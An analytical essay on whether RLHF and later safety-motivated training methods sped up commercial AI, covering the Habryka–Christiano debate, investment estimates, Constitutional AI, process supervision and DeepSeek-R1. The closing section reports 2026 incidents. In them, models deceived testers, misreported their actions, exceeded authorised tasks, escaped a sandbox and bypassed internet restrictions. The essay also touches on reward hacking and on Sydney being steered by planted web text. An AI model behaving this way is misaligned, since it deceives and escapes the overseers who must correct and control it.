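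However, RLHF improved usefulness much more than it improved capabilities. The small InstructGPT contained no more knowledge than GPT-3, and RLHF on its own made models worse on several academic tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of this loss by mixing pretraining text into the final stage of training, but the model still scored lower than GPT-3 on some of the tests. The result supports the claim about selling language models but doesn't show a direct gain in capabilities. Contractors rather than customers judged the answers, so the percentages only suggest what customers would pay for. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

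### Whether imitation could have been enough

InstructGPT's supervised model was an early attempt, and people later got much further with imitation alone. *LIMA* (2023), short for "less is more for alignment", fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, all in the style of a helpful AI assistant. It used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

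According to the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), people preferred LIMA's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, and LIMA came close to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The usual explanation is that the model already has the knowledge after pretraining, and a few examples are enough to teach it how to present that knowledge. A textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), compares this to a student who doesn't realize they know the answer until they see a few good examples. Some researchers have gone further and left the model's parameters unchanged. *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (2024) cites two studies from 2023 that got good results by steering a model only while it writes its answers.

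There are several reasons to be careful about concluding from LIMA's thousand examples that RLHF was dispensable in 2022. LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training method. By 2023, people had also seen what a good AI assistant sounds like, and it is much easier to write a thousand ideal answers after somebody has shown which answers people like. Even then, the LIMA paper reports that choosing the examples took a great deal of mental effort and would be difficult to scale up.

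The limitation that matters most for a commercial product is robustness. *LIMA* acknowledges that its model was less robust than products on the market. The model usually answered well, but an unlucky random choice of words or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people has to worry about its worst answers as well as its typical ones, and a study of average preferences doesn't measure how bad the worst ones are.

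RLHF, unlike imitation, lets developers train against bad answers. In principle this is the strongest reason to expect RLHF to matter for a public product, but it also has the least experimental evidence. Comparisons between supervised and RLHF models mostly measured which of two answers to an ordinary request was better.

### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success, which he estimated had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He also thought supervised training would have been a poor substitute, because good training dialogues would have been much more laborious to produce and developers would have had less control over the details of the model's behaviour, especially over whether it made controversial remarks. He saw such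 remarks as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

Christiano replied that several other things had changed. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were meant for software developers. It had also made the new model very easy to try. And the public had not noticed how good language models already were, so ChatGPT showed people something they would have realized at some point anyway. He thought that a version trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Other people in the discussion attributed most of the excitement to a free and convenient chat window.

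Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the family of models ChatGPT was based on. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were far weaker. Habryka compared GPT-3 with ChatGPT, and so credited RLHF with improvements that came from elsewhere. Christiano added that anyone who blamed safety-minded people for speeding up AI would have a better case against their involvement in training the large language models themselves than against RLHF.

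Two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released only days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons on similar tasks that suggested real but modest differences between them. One person who disagreed with him had run small, informal tests of whether a model's dialogue could pass for a human's. That person found text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT clearly better on the day it was released.

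Neither observation is strong evidence. OpenAI warned that it used the best datasets available at the time for each model, so the two models may have differed in data as well as training method. ChatGPT could also apparently keep track of much longer conversations, which would make its dialogue seem better whether or not RLHF helped.

The dispute is also partly about what "RLHF" means. Besides training text-davinci-002 to imitate human writers, OpenAI collected answers from its own models, had people rate them, and trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the highest-rated ones. People's preferences therefore shaped this model too, although its training used no reward model and no reinforcement learning in the usual sense. If "RLHF" means only the full procedure with a reward model, text-davinci-002 shows that a company could make a fairly good product without it. If the term covers any training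 on people's ratings, text-davinci-002 is itself a product of RLHF, and comparing it with text-davinci-003 does not show how a company would have fared without human feedback.

This distinction weakens Christiano's argument somewhat, because his estimate that RLHF added little relies on an alternative that itself used a good deal of human feedback. But it doesn't make Habryka's argument succeed, because choosing a model's best answers and training on them is a simple idea that doesn't obviously require years of research by a safety team.

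### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Users soon discovered that its internal name was Sydney, and in long conversations it insulted and threatened some of them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF.

Habryka saw this as the missing experiment. If the guess was right, a company with a strong model had used the next best method after RLHF, and he considered the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. He also pointed out that users of the forum 4chan had been trying to provoke ChatGPT for some time, with much less disastrous results.

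Branwen agreed that the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could mislead. He argued that average scores on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how profitable a model will be once people try to abuse it. But he also noted that Sydney, unlike the models Christiano had compared, read web pages while it answered, and that some users were planting text on the web to steer it. This may have caused some of its bad behaviour, which the kind of RLHF OpenAI had used for ChatGPT would not necessarily have prevented.

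Others thought Microsoft had simply done its supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, and one participant observed that text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither had gone through full RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical, and offered to bet that with more supervised training alone, Sydney would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT.

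Sydney is weak evidence that RLHF removed an obstacle. It is a single product, the account of its training is a guess, and it differed from ChatGPT in at least two other ways. But it does show that the obstacle was real, because a strong model with a chat window and an enormous audience could still embarrass its maker. The interface and the base model were not enough by themselves.

The InstructGPT experiments showed that, with the same base model, people clearly preferred answers from RLHF to answers from supervised training, and that RLHF took very little computing. Christiano himself granted that supervised fine-tuning was worse. But the experiments do not show that a ChatGPT trained only with supervised fine-tuning would have failed, and LIMA makes it likely that a determined company could have built a pleasant one. It is unclear how such a product would have behaved under abuse. To find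 out, somebody would have to train one base model both ways with the same amount of human labour, then have hostile users test both versions.

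## How much sooner preference training brought commercial AI

ChatGPT's success drew money into AI, however much RLHF contributed to that success. Blaming RLHF for this also requires estimating how much money came and how much later it would have come otherwise. Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate both in an exchange in early 2023. Neither was neutral, since Christiano had helped invent RLHF and Habryka had long criticised it. Their numbers are guesses, but they explained enough of their reasoning to show where they disagree.

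### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought $10 billion of extra investment into AI by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total varied by about 50% between years, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. That put the variation due to products at $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that. He considered this a reasonable share for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

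Christiano had objected that too many other things influence AI investment, such as GPT-3, Google's decisions and better chips, for one product to matter so much. He later withdrew part of this objection. Because independent influences sometimes cancel out, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up, but the sizes themselves do not. If AI investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences of $10 billion each would produce that swing, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. ChatGPT could therefore have moved investment by $10 billion while accounting for only 1% of the variance. Habryka admitted that he had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly, but the correction makes his $10 billion figure easier to believe.

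Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. That is a rise of 2–5% on a total of $200–500 billion. He guessed that such a rise would bring general AI (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task) one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought general AI one to four weeks closer.

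He didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a simple formula comes close to his answers. Let $g$ be the rise in investment as a fraction of the total, $T$ the time it lasts, and $e$ the fraction of a rise in investment that turns into faster progress. The lead is then roughly

$$L = e \times g \times T$$

In another discussion, Christiano guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends heavily on computing power. If money works similarly, $e$ is 0.3. A 5% rise in funding for one year would then give $0.3 \times 0.05 \times 52$, or about 0.8 weeks of extra progress.

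Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought companies would spend much of the ChatGPT money directly on developing general AI, and that this would hasten it more per dollar than spending on applications, so he counted each dollar as three to five ordinary ones. The table applies the formula with and without this weighting.

| How long investment stays 2–5% higher | Weight on each extra dollar | Lead in weeks |
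|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Three years | 1 | 0.9–2.3 |
| One year | 3–5 | 0.9–3.9 |
| Three years | 3–5 | 2.8–11.7 |

The first two rows are close to Christiano's figures and the last overlaps with Habryka's, so the weighting and the duration explain most of their disagreement. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Besides the lost time, he worried that governments would find it harder to regulate AI with both Microsoft and Google committed to it. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford but smaller rivals can't.

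The weighting depends on a guess, which Habryka called hugely uncertain, that money spent on applications hastens general AI a tenth as much as money spent directly on it. On this assumption, if all the ChatGPT money went directly to general AI, a weight of 3 requires that about a quarter of overall AI investment did too, and a weight of 5 requires about a ninth. But companies put much of the ChatGPT money into products. If only half went directly to general AI, a weight of 3 requires an overall share of about 9%, and a weight of 5 requires about 1%, which is hard to believe. The lower end of Habryka's range is therefore more plausible.

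A smaller total also makes ChatGPT's effect larger, provided its $10 billion stays the same. One participant thought $50 billion a year for each of four big companies was far too high, since it would pay for some 55,000 extra people at each of them, along with their equipment, and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. With Habryka's $100 billion for new companies, the total would be $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a rise of nearly 7%.

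All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka gave RLHF at least half of the credit, which would be at least 4–8 weeks by his numbers. Christiano thought a version trained by imitation would have had a very similar effect, so by his numbers RLHF's share might be a few days. The InstructGPT experiments suggest that RLHF accounted for around half of the improvement over GPT-3 in people's preferences, but ChatGPT also owed its success to a better base model and a free chat window. It seems a fair guess that RLHF accounted for a quarter to a half of ChatGPT's effect.

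In a footnote he added later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. The footnote covers only one person's work over four years, so it isn't an estimate of RLHF's total effect.

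### What happened after ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew faster than Habryka had expected. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), it had 100 million users by some estimates in January 2023, two months after its launch. Habryka appears to have raised his estimate of its impact by half in response, which would make it $15 billion.

Microsoft made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the technology into its Office software and the Bing search engine. The deal alone is as large as Habryka's original figure, but it doesn't prove him right. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, and Christiano thought that GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex were all major parts of OpenAI's value. Habryka expected most of the extra investment to come from Google moving money internally and from the wider industry.

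Google did respond strongly. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* cites a New York Times report that Google's management declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai redirected several teams to speed up AI development. Business Insider (2024) reported that he later poured resources into AI and brought the company's founders back to help with products. In February 2023, Google presented a rival chatbot, Bard, in a video that showed it making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply, and Fortune (2023) reported that an employee called the demonstration "demoralizing" in a question to managers. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that Pichai recalled at a 2025 conference that Google then started its Gemini models and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain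 and DeepMind.

Habryka was right that ChatGPT set off a race, but it is harder to say how much of the later spending it caused. In April 2026 PPC Land, a marketing news site, described Google's infrastructure spending as a $180 billion bet, which is nearly half of Habryka's highest guess for what all large organisations together would invest in AI in 2023. The comparison is loose because not all of Google's infrastructure is for AI, but the boom clearly became much larger than either man's calculation allowed for.

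This growth supports Habryka's view if ChatGPT caused much of it. But Pichai also says Google was already investing in its own chips and research teams, and Habryka thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Christiano suggested a better question, which is how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. A boom that would have happened anyway can still matter a great deal if it happens months earlier.

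### Who would have done it otherwise

Habryka argued that nobody else was about to do RLHF. He said that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (actually about two and a half years), no capabilities laboratory besides OpenAI and Anthropic had set up its own RLHF. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI, and he wanted an example free of Christiano's influence.

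DeepMind is the other obvious candidate. In September 2022 it presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report on the method's social effects, lists Sparrow with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as a prominent application. But DeepMind researchers had helped to write the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving had since moved there from OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind therefore all had links to the same small group of safety researchers.

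Other people may not have developed preference training themselves because they failed to see its value, or because they had no reason to while safety researchers kept publishing it. When the InstructGPT paper came out in 2022, a researcher outside OpenAI wrote in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because a model with about a hundredth of the parameters had done as well as GPT-3. By then, anybody who read the paper could see the method's commercial appeal, but it had taken safety researchers five years to get there from the first experiments.

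Christiano said that somebody would certainly have done RLHF eventually, and that his team did it "before it was a big deal commercially". He thought that John Schulman, who moved to language models because of GPT-3's success, would have developed RLHF or something equally good while building ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman might have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to commercial AI.

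In a May 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to imitate perfectly, because the model may not have been able to produce them itself. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which the model wrote answers, people edited them, and the model trained on the edited versions. Schulman said this process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning and would have been "non-trivial".

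He also explained why a chat product was easier to train than OpenAI's earlier models. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a confusing task for both the model and the people who rate its answers. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so they could judge the model's answers more easily, and the model behaved more sensibly. This insight required no safety research. A competent team with a strong model could probably have built a good assistant without the full RLHF procedure, but it would have had to discover both the chat format and a laborious training process.

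Google was the company most likely to have launched a similar chatbot if OpenAI had not. It had published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA before ChatGPT, though Schulman remembered them as better for entertainment than for practical work such as improving code. Mustafa Suleyman, who tried to get LaMDA released while he worked at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI division, called it "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to Windows Central. Pichai said at a conference covered by NDTV that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", although its version still had a lot of problems. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he put the delay at about nine months.

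Pichai has an interest in saying that Google was close, so the longer estimate is more believable. Even after the code red, Google had not launched Bard by early March 2023, three months after ChatGPT. Without a successful rival to copy and fear, Google would probably have moved more slowly.

Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have been what drew investors to AI. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and released it in March 2023. Christiano thought its release would have shown the public how good language models had become, if nothing had done so earlier. On that view, ChatGPT's launch brought commercial AI forward by at most three or four months. The same limit doesn't apply to RLHF, because OpenAI would have needed a substitute for it in GPT-4 too. OpenAI used its reinforcement learning methods on the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, and Schulman recalled that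 even these sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs".

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the alignment company Conjecture, also responds to Christiano's confidence that others would have filled the gap. It argues that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard to make them so. Few researchers were working at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so what seemed obvious to one researcher could go unused for years. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it was public, laboratories started training models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable.

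Google's history supports Conjecture's view. Google had the money, a strong model and a working chatbot, yet Pichai admitted that the sudden public interest in AI surprised him. Christiano doesn't think the field is efficient either. He thinks its most persistent mistake is preferring clever ideas to spending more on larger models, and that safety-minded people accelerated AI mainly by correcting that mistake early, when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Unlike Conjecture, he doesn't think RLHF was a neglected opportunity of the same kind. The five years between the first paper and InstructGPT support Conjecture's view, but for much of that time no model was good enough for RLHF to make it a popular product.

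Suppose a comparable product would have appeared nine months after ChatGPT. If it had attracted the same $10 billion, ChatGPT raised investment by 2–5% for nine months. The formula then gives a lead of two to four days, or up to three weeks with Habryka's weighting. But ChatGPT may instead have brought the entire investment boom forward by nine months. If investment doubles every two years, it would then be about 30% higher at any given date, and the lead after three years would be about 14 weeks even without the weighting.

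The second case is probably too pessimistic, because investors who started later would have started with better models and might have spent faster to catch up. If RLHF accounts for a quarter to a half of the effect, its share on these assumptions is at most about seven weeks and could be less than a day. So the fourth claim is probably true, but the evidence suggests that without RLHF dangerous AI would have arrived weeks later, even if commercial chatbots would have arrived most of a year later.

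### Whether an inevitable method can have done any good

One participant saw a dilemma in Christiano's defence, arguing that his work on RLHF achieved nothing for safety if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they wouldn't have.

Christiano rejected both halves. He argued that doing something sooner or differently matters a lot, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. Nobody would say that scaling up language models made no difference to AI progress just because somebody else would eventually have done it. On the other half, he argued that a harmful side effect doesn't make the work harmful overall, because one has to weigh it against the benefits.

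He is right about the logic, but if he uses inevitability to excuse the harm, he can't also claim the whole benefit. If RLHF would have come along a month later anyway, both the harm and the benefit are small. His defence works best if safety researchers gained much more time than companies did. Suppose his team's work made RLHF available for research two years early and brought dangerous AI forward by four weeks. Researchers who build on RLHF then get 100 more weeks before dangerous systems arrive, while researchers whose work doesn't use it lose four. This is possible, since companies had little reason to adopt RLHF before they had models worth selling. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF used to claim both that nobody else was likely to do the work and that the lack of RLHF wasn't holding back commercial AI. ChatGPT made the second claim much harder to believe.

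The estimate also depends on whose absence one imagines. If two laboratories would each have developed a method had the other held back, their work made a difference only when counted together. Conjecture warned that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused their own because others would have done the work anyway. The warning fairly applies to RLHF, because the laboratories that could have replaced OpenAI's safety researchers were staffed partly by their former colleagues and co-authors. Judging safety research as a whole means imagining all of these people working on something else, in which case a substitute would have taken longer to appear.

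The benefit depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano wanted to move on quickly from RLHF to harder problems, and thought people would take those problems more seriously once they had seen the basic method work and fail. Another forum participant considered it progress that AI companies now use something like RLHF by default, when a decade earlier the question was how anyone could write human values into a reward by hand.

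But Christiano said the most compelling argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well even on models as large as GPT-3, and seems to have started working only on later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, and underestimated the size needed by about a factor of a hundred. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suited small models. If so, the head start helped them much less than he had hoped, and a smaller acceleration would have cancelled the benefit.

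## Training methods after ChatGPT: AI feedback, reasoning models and release decisions

Habryka and Christiano were arguing about a method that was ready for products by 2022. Safety researchers have kept developing training methods since then, and companies now train models quite differently, so the spillover from safety research on training may have grown or shrunk.

### Replacing the human judges

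When a developer using RLHF changes its mind about what counts as a good answer, it has to pay people for new comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had a model do part of the judging. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles about avoiding harm and started from an RLHF model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests.

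In the first stage, the model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. In the wifi example, the new answer calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers repeat this four times for each prompt, picking a principle at random each time, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and helpful answers to ordinary requests.

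The second stage is RLHF, except that a model replaces the contractors who compare answers for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and another model gets a multiple-choice question about which answer better fits a principle. If the judging model gives answer A a probability of 80%, the reward model learns to predict an 80% chance that A is the better answer. People still supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the model supplied 182,831 for harmlessness.

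The developer saves money on labels. Bai and colleagues also wanted to shorten the wait between versions, and their method let a developer change the goal by editing a list instead of collecting new human judgments. They had a safety motive too, because they expected AI systems to match or exceed people at some tasks and wanted ways to supervise them that did not depend on people checking everything.

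Crowdworkers found models trained with Constitutional AI less harmful than RLHF models at any given level of helpfulness. RLHF models trained to be harmless had often become evasive, giving stock replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas the Constitutional AI model almost always engaged with the request and explained its objections. However, the comparison favoured the Constitutional AI model because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were harmless. The people who had labelled the RLHF model's training data had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion, so some of the improvement may have come from the difference in instructions. With too much training, the Constitutional AI model became preachy and added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its refusals.

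Constitutional AI made a model more useful without teaching it anything new about the world, so its direct effect on capabilities was small. Cheap AI labels probably had a larger effect, because developers can also use them to train models to be helpful. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its R1 model. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, and the company trained a reward model for helpfulness on the 66,000 pairs with clear enough judgments. DeepSeek says it built on its own earlier procedure, so Anthropic's influence is plausible but undocumented.

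Other companies would probably have tried AI judges soon anyway. In a test with 438 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that pretrained models were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and that larger models did better. Any company spending heavily on human labels therefore had a reason to try AI judges.

### Rewarding each step of a solution

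Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. They matter more for spillover than chat models because their training makes them much better at mathematics and programming. If reasoning models developed from RLHF, Christiano and his colleagues would have sped up capabilities directly as well as by attracting investment.

The best-documented link is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study by OpenAI researchers. It compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems: outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right, and process supervision, which gives feedback on each step.

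One of their problems involves a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is $x$, then $5x = 6x - 14$, so $x = 14$. Suppose a model mistakenly writes $5x = 6x - 7$ but still concludes that $x = 14$. Outcome supervision treats this solution as good because the two errors cancel out, whereas process supervision marks the faulty step as wrong.

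The researchers paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model then estimated the probability $p$ that each step of a new solution was correct, and scored the solution by multiplying the probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

A single doubtful step therefore lowers the whole score. A solution whose four steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.15. For each test problem, a model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of a set of 500 hard problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing solutions with the step-by-step reward model gave correct answers to 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

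Lightman and colleagues had both performance and safety in mind. They wanted models to make fewer logical mistakes, and they believed process supervision helped alignment because people can follow the steps and because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the method among techniques for getting more capability out of existing models. It estimates the gain at about 8% over outcome supervision and notes that the labels take a lot of human labour. This is a spillover in the strict sense, since the models solved problems they would otherwise have got wrong.

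The study took less from RLHF than one might expect. Labellers judged whether each step was correct rather than which answer they preferred. The model that wrote the solutions had never gone through RLHF, and the researchers deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning. Their reward models based on final answers followed earlier OpenAI work on checking mathematical solutions. The study did share with RLHF the idea of a network that learns from human judgments and scores new answers. Two of its co-authors, John Schulman and Jan Leike, an author of the 2017 paper, had also worked on RLHF.

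### Rewarding the right answer

DeepSeek trained its reasoning models mainly on problems whose answers a program could check. To make R1-Zero, it took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its working and answer in the required format. No person judged the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

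The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with one another. If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are over all 16 answers. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over the whole run, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could have marked.

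DeepSeek also explained why it rejected reward models for this purpose, whether they judged steps or final answers. It had found that a model under heavy reinforcement learning learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power.

| | Lightman and colleagues | *DeepSeek-R1* |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | None for the model that wrote the solutions | GRPO, a simpler form of the algorithm used in RLHF |
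| Source of the reward for reasoning | A network trained on human labels for each step | Programs that check answers |
| Use of preference reward models | None | Only for general requests, late in training |
| People in common with OpenAI's RLHF papers | Several, including Leike and Schulman | None among the core contributors |
| Code | OpenAI's own | DeepSeek's own |

The documented link from RLHF to R1 is the training algorithm. R1 was trained with GRPO, a simplified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and others published in 2017 and OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict future rewards. GRPO removes that network by comparing answers within a group. But Schulman's team designed PPO as a general reinforcement learning algorithm, not for learning from human preferences.

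R1 also used preference training directly. DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage. Over the whole stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers a judge prefers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The stage also included reasoning problems, so preference training may not explain all of the change, but as with InstructGPT, it seems mainly to have improved usefulness. R1-Zero had been hard to read and had mixed languages in its reasoning. A separate reward for keeping to one language made R1's reasoning easier to read but made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

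Reasoning models might have come much later without RLHF, but this is conjecture. RLHF gave companies practice in running reinforcement learning on large language models, and probably made them want algorithms that need less computation, like GRPO. DeepSeek also found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it used for pretraining, so R1 may have learned indirectly from models trained with RLHF. But reinforcement learning on a score that a computer can calculate is much older than RLHF. Christiano's team developed RLHF for tasks without such a score, whereas DeepSeek succeeded by choosing tasks that have one. Rewards for each step may also have contributed to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but this too is conjecture because OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1.

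Process rewards now supplement answer checking, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). They are useful when a right or wrong final answer gives a model very little information. Researchers also no longer need people to label the steps. In Math-Shepherd, a model continues from a given step several times, and the step's label is the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that a network trained to judge steps can be gamed, like any learned judge, a weakness that answer checking removed. The human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected thus probably had a modest effect on when reasoning models appeared.

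A larger spillover may still come from safety research on reward models. DeepSeek could not use answer checking for tasks such as writing, and hoped that somebody would build a reward model robust enough for long training. Safety researchers want this too, because a model exploiting its reward is a basic alignment failure. If they succeed, companies will be able to use heavy reinforcement learning on many more kinds of work.

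### When alignment holds up a release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of alignment failures found in internal safety tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

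Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. In mid-November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

Safety problems also interrupted training. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model bypassed its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later,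 on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

OpenAI has since formally required evidence of alignment before development can proceed. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. In November, it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requirements for a safety review between stages of development and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

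Under such rules, a training method that stops a model from misreporting its actions lets the company sell the model sooner. The method may also let the company continue a training run, which speeds up capabilities without any help from customers or investors. RLHF had no such direct effect in 2022, when no comparable rule applied. Alignment has also become a selling point. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November, and a headline on its *Safety* news page described the product as advancing "aligned cybersecurity agents".

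Better training would not have shortened every delay, however. OpenAI ended its September pause by improving security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, then fixed the flaws they found. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a product whose release depended on a better training method.

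How much such a method also improves safety depends on whether the company would otherwise have lowered its standards. Suppose researchers find a way in January to make a model honest about its actions, and the company would otherwise have needed until June. If the company would have waited until then to release the model, users get an equally honest model either way, and the method's main effect is to bring the release forward by five months. If the company would have released the dishonest model in March because of competition, the method makes the released model safer.

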